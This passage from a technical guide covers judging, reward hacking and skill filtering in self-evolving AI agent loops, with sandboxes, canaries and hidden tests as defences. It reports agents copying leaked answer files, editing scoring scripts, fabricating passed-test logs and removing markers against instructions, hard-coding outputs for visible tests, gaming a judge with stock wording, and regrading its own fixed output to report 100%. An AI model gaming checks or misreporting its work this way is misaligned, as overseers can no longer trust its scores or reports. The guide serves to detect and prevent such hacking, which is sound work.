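Simple arithmetic illustrates why. The figures here are invented and are not the paper's. Suppose a skill truly succeeds 20% of the time, and the loop removes any skill whose measured pass rate is below 50%. True successes always pass, and the judge also passes a fraction f of the failures. Then:

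measured pass rate = 0.20 + 0.80 × f

The loop removes the skill when f is 30%, because the measured rate is 44%, but keeps it when f is 40% and the measured rate is 52%. At f = 37.5%, the long-run measured rate reaches the 50% limit. From there upwards, the loop removes the skill only if an unlucky early run takes the measured rate below 50%. More data makes removal less likely. With f at 40%, the measured rate would fall below 50% by chance about a third of the time after 20 uses, and almost never after 10,000.

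If the errors are instead symmetric, with the judge reversing a fraction e of all verdicts, the measured rate is 0.20 + 0.60 × e. This stays below 50% until e reaches 50%, when the judge's verdicts are no better than chance.

The measured error rates of the video-question judges illustrate the contrast, though those judges did a different task. With the first balanced set of examples, the judge passed 46% of bad answers and failed 37% of good ones. At those rates, a skill that truly succeeds 20% of the time would score about 49%, just low enough to be removed. With mostly "yes" examples, the same skill would score 79%.

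For a skill with true success rate s and a removal limit t, the critical false-pass rate is (t − s) ÷ (1 − s). A low limit therefore needs a very accurate judge. *SkillMentor* (2026) describes a system that removes skills whose success rate falls below 5%. If a judge supplied that system's verdicts, a false-pass rate of 5% would be enough to keep a skill that never worked.

False passes also distort comparisons of results with and without the skill. If the judge passes the same fraction f of failures in both cases, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − f). When f is 50%, a skill that lowers success by 20 points appears to lower it by only 10, so a rule that removes skills that lower measured success by more than 10 points would keep it.

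Zhang and colleagues found that skill retirement failed across domains and at different underlying failure rates. It kept working only with graders that gave almost no false passes, which made them close to a verifier. An operator could easily miss this failure because a library with a size limit keeps discarding skills to make room, so the log still shows removals even though the agent no longer removes skills for failing.

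The overall score may not change either. Output quality fell only where the same false passes also deprived the agent of material for new skills. The fault is harmful even when the score holds steady, because the agent can no longer remove a bad skill, and the next one it writes may do more damage than the last.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a defect-injection audit before deployment. The operator plants known failures, measures what share the judge passes, and compares it with the loop's removal threshold. The shop can make this comparison with the formula above. Suppose its judge passes 25 of 100 planted failures and the removal threshold is 50%. A skill that truly succeeds 20% of the time should score about 40% and be removed, but one that truly succeeds 35% of the time would score about 51% and stay.

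### Whether the judge could do the task itself

False passes are likely when a judge doesn't know the right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) start from the premise in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself and compare results. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c. The judge then passes a correct answer with probability c. It passes a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly. The judge is therefore more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one only when c is greater than 1/k, the success rate of random guessing.

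Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of five-option research mathematics questions on its own. By the formula, it should pass 27% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones, a difference too small to be much use. Chen and colleagues measured how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question, counting ties as half. It did so 49% of the time, no better than chance. On factual questions, 57% of which it could solve, it did so 74% of the time.

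A judge needs to be able to solve the task, but that alone doesn't make it reliable. If the judge and the agent learned from similar data, they may favour the same wrong answer, and the judge will then pass more failures than the formula predicts. Comparing answers to the same question also matters, because a judge that only gives easy questions higher scores can appear to recognise good answers. This effect added 12 points on the factual questions.

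Published benchmark results are a poor guide to c, so the operator should measure the judge on the loop's own tasks. Claude Sonnet scored 84.0% on a set of graduate science questions when Chen and colleagues counted only the questions it finished, and 62.6% when they counted unfinished answers as wrong. It scored 54.7% on a similar but less widely circulated set.

For loops that already have a verifier, Chen and colleagues propose testing the judge safely by running it beside the verifier and recording its scores without letting them influence the loop. They also let judges control the gate in a few short runs. On factual questions, the judge that had passed their screen accepted no harmful changes, while one that had failed it had a false-accept rate of 33%. On mathematics, a judge that had failed the screen had a false-accept rate of 50%, and the agent ended with 23.8% correct, compared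 with 35.0% under a gate that decided at random.

But the judge that passed the screen was too strict. It rejected 44% of the improvements, and the agent finished at 82.5%, lower than with the random gate (87.5%) or the verifier (90.8%). With two or three runs per gate, these differences only suggest that the screen is better at predicting whether a judge will let harmful changes through than whether the agent will improve.

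The theory covers questions with a single right answer. For open-ended work like the shop's, a rough equivalent would be to have the judge write its own replies to the complaints and have staff grade them.

### When success happens out of the judge's sight

Some judges fail because they don't have access to the evidence they need. Park and Choi had an agent edit the sign-up pages of an invented web service to attract more users. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent made six changes per run, and one of three gates decided whether to keep each change. The first gate accepted the agent's own verdict. The second used a stronger model, which read the files and the changes and was told to reject anything without evidence. The third used the simulator's count. They ran each gate three times, starting from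 about 33 sign-ups.

| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own verdict | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator's count | 0%, by design | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. Relying on its own verdict, it made real gains early on, then gradually lost them by making plausible additions that the loop also recorded as successes.

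The stronger judge accepted a redesigned banner that reduced sign-ups by 23, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. But when success depended on features visible in the files, such as an email field and exactly three steps, the same judge accepted no useless changes. The agent, judging its own work, still accepted them half the time.

This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the simulator's rules were invented. The judge had no way to learn those rules, whereas a judge on a real website could at least use its knowledge of real customers. The simulator also rewarded the agent for removing email verification and ignored the risk of letting in unverified users, which the judge reasonably pointed out.

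Even so, the experiment suggests a free check. For each thing the judge has to assess, the operator can ask where the evidence is. In the shop, the conversation shows that the agent promised a refund, but only the payment records show whether the customer received it. Either the judge needs access to those records, or a program that has access should check the refund instead.

### Repairing the judge and testing it again

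Most people would start fixing a poor judge by improving its instructions. Wahi tried this over six rounds with the code-quality judge. Exact agreement is the share of the 54 directories where the judge's score equals the reference score, and average error is the mean distance between the two scores on the five-point scale.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
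| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric achieved nothing. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric the same but had the judge give its reasons before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. According to Wahi, a model that writes the score first then invents reasons to support it. Asking for the reasons first prevents this, whereas a model can ignore an instruction to be strict.

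The change is worth making because it needs no extra resources, but the evidence for it is weak. It raised the result from 23 directories to 28, only three more than the original rubric achieved. These figures come from single runs, and a calibrated model supplied most of the reference labels, so the table mainly shows how closely one model agrees with another.

Another approach leaves the judge alone and adjusts its scores. The method in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* first measures how far scores move under changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting. It then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. If D is the original set of answers, D′ is the same set with one answer altered in this way, and M gives the adjusted scores, the method guarantees that

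Pr[‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ] ≤ δ

The probability that the altered answer moves the scores by more than a chosen tolerance τ is at most δ. In tests on 500 questions with four older judges, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, the adjusted scores had a 61 to 99% correlation with the original rankings.

The guarantee applies to one fixed set of answers, and only to biases that someone has measured or unknown biases that are no larger. A self-evolving agent produces different answers after every accepted change, so the operator would have to renew the guarantee each time. The guarantee also does little for a loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate. Pulling all the scores towards the centre doesn't change their order, so a candidate that won on style still wins unless the noise reverses a close result. The method is more useful for deciding how large a difference in scores must be before a gate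 acts on it.

Any of these repairs, or a new model version, produces a judge with unknown error rates. Ahmad and colleagues changed a judge's behaviour drastically by swapping four examples. The operator should keep the labelled cases and planted defects and rerun them after every change to the judge's model, prompt, examples or output format. The operator should also add fresh cases from the current agent, because it may make mistakes that its first version never made.

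### How much authority the judge should have

A judge should at least have no power to alter what it grades. *AEVAL* (2026) describes an agent that found a configuration entry missing while testing a skill. The agent repaired the skill, ran it again and graded it using criteria it had written after seeing the corrected output. It then reported a 100% pass rate, which gave the developer's broken version a passing grade.

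Wahi's system goes further and makes the judge's verdict advisory. Fixed rules screen each proposed prompt change before the judge sees it, and the judge cannot overrule a rejection. If the judge approves the change, the system applies it, reruns the test cases, and reverses it if the pass rate falls. Over about fifty iterations, the fixed rules stopped or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of those, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. It had based that approval on the text of the change, which doesn't show how the agent will behave.

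Rerunning the cases uses most of the tokens. On Wahi's largest suite, drafting and reviewing a change took about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation took about 45 million. People also have to write the fixed checks, which catch only the problems they anticipated. For example, a check for forbidden instructions misses the same instruction in unfamiliar words. The arrangement also depends on a judge when a model grades the rerun cases, as with contract edits. The rule that compares the two pass rates is fixed, but the rates include the judge's errors. Wahi lists wrong ordering of severity and rigid matching of wording as problems without a mechanical solution.

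*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as *The Blind Curator*, takes a different approach to work that no fixed program can grade by letting the metric evolve along with the agent. The metric combines small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw, and a search adds, changes and drops them. The search tries to make the metric match a reference set of ten items while staying consistent with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. A separate reference set, which the search never reads, serves as an audit. The result is a list of detectors that a person can inspect.

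In tests on code, database queries and report writing, agents that learned from the evolved metric improved 88 to 110% as much as the same agents did with true answers or the best available rubric.

This needs far fewer labels than a full benchmark, but it depends heavily on them. When the researchers removed the safeguards tied to the reference items, the metric no longer detected anything useful. With only ten items, a bad metric can also pass by luck. One that is wrong on a quarter of all cases has about a 6% chance of matching all ten, and a search that tries hundreds of metrics will find some that do. The consensus and the hidden audit set reduce this risk, though a bad metric can also pass a small audit set by luck.

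The agent also found a way to game the metric for reports. An independent judge caught this, and adding one detector fixed it. The final check also relied on a language model, which knew the task and preferred the new reports to the originals in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner.

*SkillCoach* (2026), which evolves rubrics for grading how agents use skills, has the same dependence, because a model compares its rubrics with references written by people. Automatic measures of a rubric's quality can't yet replace that judgement. When *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gave rubrics the wrong weights without changing their wording, 16 of its 17 quality signals didn't detect the change. Merging several criteria into one made the rubrics worse but raised their average relevance score, so a search that optimised that score would favour merged criteria.

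Wahi's arrangement suits work where the worst failures break a rule that someone can write down, such as a refund above the purchase price. An evolved metric makes more sense for work such as reports, which may have few such rules, provided that people supply more than ten reference items and withhold some from the search. The shop could use fixed limits for refunds and an evolved metric for whether replies are clear and helpful. In either case, whether the loop may retire skills on the judge's verdicts alone should depend on how often the judge passes planted defects.

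## Preventing and detecting reward hacking

A judge or verifier can do well on every labelled case and still fail once a loop starts searching for higher scores. An agent, or the proposer that rewrites it, has three main ways to raise the score without doing the work.

| Form of reward hacking | How it usually shows | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the answers or the scoring code | Perfect or impossible scores | A sandbox, with canary cases to reveal leaks |
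| Fitting the visible tests | Gains on the tests the loop uses, but not on others | Hidden tests |
| Pleasing the judge | The judge's score rises while fixed measures of the same work stay flat | A fixed measure beside the judge |

### Reaching the answers or the scoring code

In Wahi's early test runs, the agents could browse files, and their working folders still held results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Wahi reconstructs one run from the logs. The agent reasoned about the task as intended for eleven steps, then decided the task was ambiguous and looked through its folder instead of going back to the contract. It opened the old results, found the expected answer, wrote in its reasoning that it would output that exact text, and did so.

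Agents that could access these files scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. Wahi deleted the old results, removed the file tools and ran the same skill again. The score fell to 68.1%, or 32 cases. On five smaller suites, agents scored 100% with access to the answers and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it. Since Wahi changed two things at once, some of the difference may come from the missing tools, but the agent's reasoning leaves little doubt that it took its answers from the files. On the smallest suite, the agent passed eight of nine cases without access, so a perfect score there would have looked plausible.

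An agent that can edit the scoring code can raise its score without solving the task. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) built a loop that rewrites the harness (the code around the model) of agents that write secure software. As a test, they ran it without the protections on the scoring files. The agent immediately edited the script that computed the score, and the run reported 100% on every measure.

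An agent can also fake the evidence that a scorer relies on. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrote its own code. In one case, the agent never ran its unit tests but wrote a log showing that they had passed. The log stayed in its context, so the agent later treated its changes as tested. The researchers then had the system try to reduce such fabrications and scored it with a function that looked for special markers. In some cases the agent removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and the function falsely reported success.

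### Building the sandbox

A sandbox is a closed environment in which the agent can do its task and little else. The setup that Yu and colleagues use, with Wahi's clean-up of old results added, works like this:

1. Start each evaluation in a fresh container with no network access and with limits on computing power, memory and time.
2. Leave reference solutions and hidden tests out of the container altogether, so that there is nothing to find.
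3. Delete cached results from earlier runs.
4. Copy the scoring program, the task definitions and the tests before each change to the agent, and restore them afterwards, so that no edit to them can last.

The proposer can rewrite any part of the harness but cannot change anything that scores it. This boundary needs care when the agent includes its own tests. Yu and colleagues let the harness's self-tests evolve with the rest of its code, and the easiest way to get past a failing self-test is to delete it. Their loop therefore checks that every named test in the parent version still exists in the new one.

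Sandboxes can also make honest agents fail. In one of Wahi's tool-free runs, four cases timed out because the prompt told the agent to read a reference file that it could no longer open. Adding a line that told the agent to skip the file fixed only two of them. The other two passed after Wahi moved that line above the original instruction and stated that it took priority.

A sandbox blocks only the routes to reward hacking its builders know about, so an operator also needs a way to detect others that remain open.

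### Canary cases

Wahi discovered the leaked answers by accident. One of the 47 contract cases had a faulty reference answer that required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, yet the cheating runs passed the case. Wahi now plants one case like this, called a canary, in each suite and looks for a leak before trusting a perfect score. In about fifty rounds of optimisation, a canary flagged a possible leak once.

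The shop could write a canary, a test complaint whose reference answer contains a discount code that appears nowhere else. An agent can't guess the code, so if it turns up in a reply, the agent has seen the answer file. A plain text match should grade this case, because a lenient judge might pass a reply without the code and set off a false alarm. The proposer should not see the canary among the agent's failures, because it might try to fix the failure by steering the agent towards a nonsensical answer, much as Wahi's loop deleted correct tax rules to satisfy a wrong label.

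Watching the canary itself is also safer than waiting for a perfect score, since an agent that copies only some answers may never reach 100%. If an agent copies the answers to a random 20% of cases, one canary would detect the copying 20% of the time, and five would detect it about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Real canaries might work better, because they are designed to be confusing and Wahi's agent began to search when a task confused it.

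A canary detects leaked answers however the agent got them, including by routes nobody foresaw. An agent that recognised the canary could fail it on purpose, though Wahi has not seen this happen. A canary also does not detect an agent that games the score without having seen the answers.

### Fitting the visible tests

An agent can build something that passes the tests it can see and little else. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. A hidden set combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements. The researchers then calculated:

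gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every task comes with a reference program that passes both sets, so an agent could in principle get full marks on both, leaving a gap of zero.

The most blatant failure came when the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The agent instead stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it compared candidates only on their visible test scores.

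Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never made the features work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not handle columns from joined tables. Zhao and colleagues count such cases in their measure of reward hacking, although they say the agent wasn't deliberately cheating. The gap between visible and hidden test scores therefore shows how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work, whatever the cause, and this is what matters when deciding whether to keep a change.

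Most agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores were little help in identifying which programs worked. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Yu and colleagues saw the same problem in a self-evolving loop with no judge. Their agents filled in missing code in real C and C++ projects, and a program checked whether the result passed functional tests and blocked a known attack. In one variant, the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any new version whose functional score did not fall. This variant passed both checks on all 30 tasks used for the search, compared with 46.7% for the original harness.

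Yu and colleagues read the winning version's transcripts and found that its code was not secure. The agent had learned to satisfy these particular checks. It had not touched the scoring files, since the researchers had kept all the sandbox protections on. They give no hidden-test score for this variant, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

### Hidden tests and limits on copying

Yu and colleagues ran hidden tests on their main system and two rival loops. They set aside 30 tasks with the same crash families as the search tasks and 30 with new crash families. The table shows how many percentage points each loop added to the original harness's security score.

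| Loop | Search tasks | Hidden tasks, familiar crashes | Hidden tasks, new crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Meta-harness, which rewrites the harness as one block | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Harmony Harness | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain disappeared on unfamiliar tasks. Several of the versions it produced were hard-coded to expect the faults found in the search tasks. One assumed that every task contained the same kind of memory error in the same kind of routine, which was true of enough search tasks for the loop to keep that version. Harmony Harness kept more of its gain, but its search score still overstated the improvement on unfamiliar tasks by 16.6 points.

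To use hidden tests this way, an operator should set them aside before the first round and include some task types that the loop never practises on. The shop could hold back all warranty complaints and a random share of the others. The proposer must not learn which hidden cases failed. Wahi's loop gives it only the overall pass rate, because details of individual failures would turn hidden tests into visible ones. Whether the hidden score should also decide which updates to keep is a question about the gate's design.

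Hidden tests can't catch a failure that neither test set checks for. If the shop never tests whether replies disclose another customer's address, replies can disclose one and still score high on the hidden tests. Making the visible tests harder doesn't remove the need for hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

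An operator can also make memorisation harder. In Wahi's loop, a proposed edit may normally change at most two instructions and add one example. The example must replace names and dates with placeholders and reconstruct the situation instead of quoting the case that prompted the edit. The judge that reviews edits also checks for runs of about ten or more words copied from a test case.

Banning specific details would remove useful rules. A contract rule that limits terms to a certain number of months is sound if the number comes from a published standard, but not if the proposer inferred it from three failed cases. The two rules might have identical wording. Wahi's test is whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the suite. No fixed program can answer that, so the judge decides.

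Yu and colleagues also use a language model to look for overfit edits, which help only on the search tasks. They give the model the edit and the diagnosis behind it but withhold the detailed record of failures, because almost any edit looks principled next to a real failure that it fixes. They describe testing this model by planting 11 kinds of overfit edit, but report no detection rates. Until someone measures them, this check is an extra screen that takes little compute, not a replacement for hidden tests.

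### Pleasing the judge

Wahi's compliance agents had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule, mark the offending text, and explain why. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's, but it gave too much weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser exploited this weakness without any hint in the record of earlier changes, rewriting the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but according to Wahi, the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

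Hiding the judge's rubric would not have prevented this, because the optimiser could find what worked from the scores alone. Hidden test cases also don't help much if the same judge grades them. Wahi expects a held-out set to catch blatant examples, but the preamble should raise the judge's scores just as much on new contracts.

A measure that does not depend on the judge is more useful. Wahi's suites score the decision, the marked text and the explanation separately, and fixed rules grade the first two. If the explanation score jumps by 57 points while the agent finds no more defects, the operator should read some explanations before accepting the change. The operator can also remove the added wording, keep the reasoning, and have the judge grade the answers again. If the score drops sharply, the added wording was what had raised it.

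This control is weakest on the tasks where it would be most useful, such as judging the tone of a reply. There may be no fixed measure to compare with the judge's scores, and a second model may favor the same phrases as the judge. People then have to grade a sample of the outputs.

### Separating the power to propose from the power to apply

Many hacks depend on one component having two powers. An agent that answers the test and can also browse the evaluation files may read the answers. A proposer that can approve its own edits may approve ones that flatter the scorer. Wahi's system divides these powers as follows:

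1. An orchestrator, the only component with tools, runs the agent on the test cases and collects the failures.
2. A critic reads the failures and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest new wording, so it has no edit of its own to justify.
3. The proposer turns the diagnosis into a small edit. It never sees the scoring software and cannot apply the edit.
4. Fixed checks reject an edit that is too large, breaks the output format, or tells the agent to read files or run commands.
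5. A judge can reject any of the remaining edits but cannot rewrite them. Only the orchestrator can apply an approved edit, or undo it after rerunning the test cases.

The critic, the proposer and the judge are separate model calls, and each starts every round with no memory of earlier ones. The orchestrator gives them all their material, so they cannot search the environment for answers. This concentrates a great deal of power in the orchestrator, which Wahi prefers because every consequential action then passes through one place that people can inspect.

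Three times, the fixed checks stopped an edit that told the agent to read files or run commands. Such an edit could have exposed the answers again without the proposer accessing any files itself.

Dividing the powers does not stop a hack that looks like an ordinary edit. The preamble that the judge approved broke no rule and needed no special access. The arrangement may also let the proposer learn what the judge accepts without improving the edit. After a rejection, the proposer gets up to three attempts to revise the edit and retains the judge's objections, so an edit that passes on the third attempt may not be any better. Wahi limits the number of attempts but considers this only a partial solution.

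### Removing suspected hacks before they become parents

Some loops keep a pool of candidates and build new versions from the best of them. A hack with an inflated score can then become the parent of many later versions. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) adds a second agent to check for such hacks. After the scoring program grades a candidate, this agent reads the candidate's code in a separate session and decides whether the code solves the problem or exploits the scorer. The loop bars any candidate the agent flags from becoming a parent.

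The researchers tested this on a geometry puzzle in which a program must fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result is 2.634. Without the second agent, runs with GPT-5.2-Codex recorded scores above ten billion.

Simple geometry rules out such a score. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's area of 1, so

π × (r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1, and therefore r₁ + … + r₂₆ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

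A fixed rule can reject anything above that limit with very little compute. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 when they compared the runs without a second agent. Only hacks with plausible scores need a reviewer.

The second agent flagged an average of 7.8% of GPT-5.2-Codex's candidates in one setup and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of past attempts. It flagged none from the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more often, but their evidence comes from one puzzle, two models and two runs per setup, and they do not report how often the second agent was right. The zero for the cheaper model is believable, though, because it never recorded an impossible score even when its work wasn't checked.

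In SpecBench, by contrast, weaker models had larger gaps. The results are compatible because they measure different things. Stronger models are better at finding flaws in a scoring program, while weaker models more often write programs that pass simple tests but do not work as a whole.

There is only weak evidence that the second agent improves the search. Ishibashi and colleagues report that it helped GPT-5.2-Codex, but after they discarded the impossible scores, the best result in the runs without the database was 2.63599 whether or not the second agent was used. With the database, the best result was lower with the second agent (2.63110) than without it (2.63599). Reviewing also used part of a fixed budget. In the runs without the database, it cut GPT-5.2-Codex's candidates from 452 to 338. For the cheaper model, which had no hacks to remove, the best result dropped from 2.63586 to 2.62721.

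Such a reviewer is another judge, so the operator should test it in the same way, with planted hacks and clean originals. If it misses a hack, the hacked candidate still becomes a parent. If it flags an unusual but legitimate solution, the loop loses a good idea, and nobody will notice unless someone reads the rejected candidates.

### A lineage in which reward hacking declined

Reward hacking does not have to increase as a loop runs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a loop that rewrites a research agent's code. The agent improves programs and sees a public score while it works, but the loop grades each rewritten agent on private data and keeps the rewrite only if this grade is the highest so far. In eight days the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

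The researchers also tested agents from this lineage on a type of task that had not been used for selection. Each agent wrote GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor, and saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then used the kernels in the training of three small models and measured their speed again. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2% faster on its own but crashed during training or lost more than half its speed-up there. The method comes from Zhao and colleagues' SpecBench, which the same company produced.

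The original agent hacked on 21 of 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program (55%). The agent from the 47th rewrite hacked on 15 (39%), and the agent from the 85th, the last rewrite that the loop kept, hacked on 12 (32%). The difference between these two rewrites is only three pairs. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years hacked on 39%.

This is evidence against the idea that selecting for a high score must lead to reward hacking, and the test used unfamiliar tasks. But Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which rewrites caused the decline. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a private test will score the work and an instruction to prefer robust solutions, which may have helped. Another new rule, meant to avoid choosing a lucky high score, can't explain the decline, because it never changed the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on other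 held-out tasks.

Private grading may also have helped reduce hacking. Across three runs of the loop, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that selected on that score might have kept them. The researchers did not report a comparison loop that selects on the public score, which would be needed to tell whether private grading reduced hacking. They also give hacking rates for only one lineage.

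The measured rate of hacking could also fall for other reasons. A kernel that crashes during training counts as a hack even if the agent made an honest mistake, so better engineering would lower the rate. Producing fewer kernels that run faster in isolation would also lower it, because only those kernels can count as hacks.

One change in the final agent affected the scoring. A script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the loop added a patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the patch repaired the flaw instead of exploiting it. But a loop that can patch its scorer can also weaken it, so someone outside the loop should review and apply such repairs.

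## Filtering what the agent learns from

An agent can complete a task honestly and still draw a bad lesson from it. The shop's agent might refund a delivery charge because the courier lost a parcel, then store the rule that every late parcel earns a refund, even when the customer caused the delay by typing the wrong address. A filter is meant to stop the agent from applying that rule to later customers.

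A loop can filter an item before storing it, when the agent retrieves it for a new task, or later, after results suggest that it does harm. All three work for memories, skills and tools, because the agent reads or runs them afresh each time. The operator has to filter training examples before the update, because weight changes are hard to undo selectively.

### What happens when a loop stores everything

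In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a loop that stores every new skill with one that checks each skill first. They used Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult tasks in which an agent types commands into a real computer terminal and a fixed program grades the result. The agent learned from 50 tasks, another 14 were used to test candidate skills, and 25 were reserved for a final test. After each of five rounds, the agent wrote new skills based on its attempts, and every accepted skill went into its context for the next round.

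| Round | Success, storing everything | Skills | Success, checking first | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent succeeded 46% of the time. The loop that stored everything did much better for two rounds, then lost most of its gain. On the 17 hardest tasks, its success rate fell from 53% in round 2 to 35% in round 5, the same rate as with the hand-written skills alone.

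Shang and colleagues write the growth of the library as

Mᵣ = Mᵣ₋₁ ∪ G(Sᵣ)

where M is the library, S is the set of new skills from round r, and G is the filter. In the first loop G lets everything through. The agent writes the new skills with the old library in its context, so a flaw in an old skill can find its way into a new one. Two skills can also be harmless separately and give conflicting advice together.

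The size of the skill library may matter too. *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a 2026 survey, cites a study in which performance dropped sharply once a single agent's library grew past roughly 64 to 128 skills. The peak at 105 skills falls in that range, though the agents and tasks were different.

### Four checks before storage

In the second loop, a new skill starts out invisible to the agent. It has to pass the first three checks on its own and the fourth alongside other skills.

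1. **Format check.** A fixed program confirms that the skill has the required fields, such as a name and a condition for when to use it.
2. **Replay.** The agent attempts the 14 held-out tasks with the skill and without it. The loop rejects the skill if the success rate falls. A skill that makes no difference passes, since it might still help in combination with others.
3. **Semantic review.** A language model reads the skill once, looking for invented facts, unsafe advice and contradictions with skills already in the library.
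4. **Joint selection.** Starting from an empty set, the loop adds whichever skill most improves results on the 14 tasks, then the next, and stops when no remaining skill helps. It averages three replays for each combination.

Shang and colleagues then switched off one check at a time.

| Checks in use | Success after five rounds | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 72% | 37 |
| No format check | 70% | 37 |
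| No semantic review | 68% | 40 |
| No joint selection | 64% | 58 |
| No replay | 62% | 45 |

Replay matters most, which makes sense because it is the only one of the first three checks that measures what the agent does. A skill can be well formatted and sound sensible but still make the agent fail more often. Dropping joint selection let in 21 more skills that had passed the other checks, and success fell by 8 points, as would be expected if some of them conflicted. The 2-point difference for the format check is a single task and could easily be chance.

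With only 14 tasks, the replay is also imprecise. A single task changes the success rate by about 7 percentage points. A skill that lowered the success rate from 50% to 40% would still pass more than a third of the time if the agent tried each task once with the skill and once without it.

Each replay has the agent, itself a language model, work through 14 hard tasks, although Shang and colleagues say the checks take little compute because replay needs no judge. They say joint selection needs at most 14 extra replays a round for up to 15 candidates, but comparing all the remaining candidates after every addition, as their description implies, could take as many as 105. However, the checks use compute only once, while the agent carries a stored skill in every later attempt. In round 5, an attempt used 0.94 million tokens with the filtered library and 1.19 million with the unfiltered one.

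### How much weight the result can bear

The 72% was measured on the same 50 tasks that supplied the skills, so it may partly reflect familiarity with those tasks. On the 25 reserved tasks, the filtered library raised the same model's success rate from 32% to 44%, less than half the gain on the learning tasks. It also raised four other models' success rates by 8 to 16 points, or two to four tasks each. Shang and colleagues don't report results for the unfiltered library on the reserved tasks.

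On a second benchmark of 200 short command-line tasks, the success rate was 57.5% with the hand-written skills, 65.5% with the unfiltered library and 69.0% with the filtered one. So the unfiltered library, which had apparently collapsed, still clearly helped on easier tasks, and filtering added only 3.5 points.

With 50 tasks, the 95% confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. The final 22-point difference between the two loops is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 62% to 50% is less certain to be real, because it amounts to six tasks. The paper shows only one run of each loop, which is too little to support Shang and colleagues' claim that chance could not produce two such differently shaped curves.

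### Why deleting the bad skills recovered so little

Deleting bad skills after they had entered the library recovered little of the lost performance in a test by Shang and colleagues. Success had dropped by 12.3 points between rounds 3 and 5, and removing eight harmful skills from the unfiltered library after round 5 recovered only 1.7 of those points.

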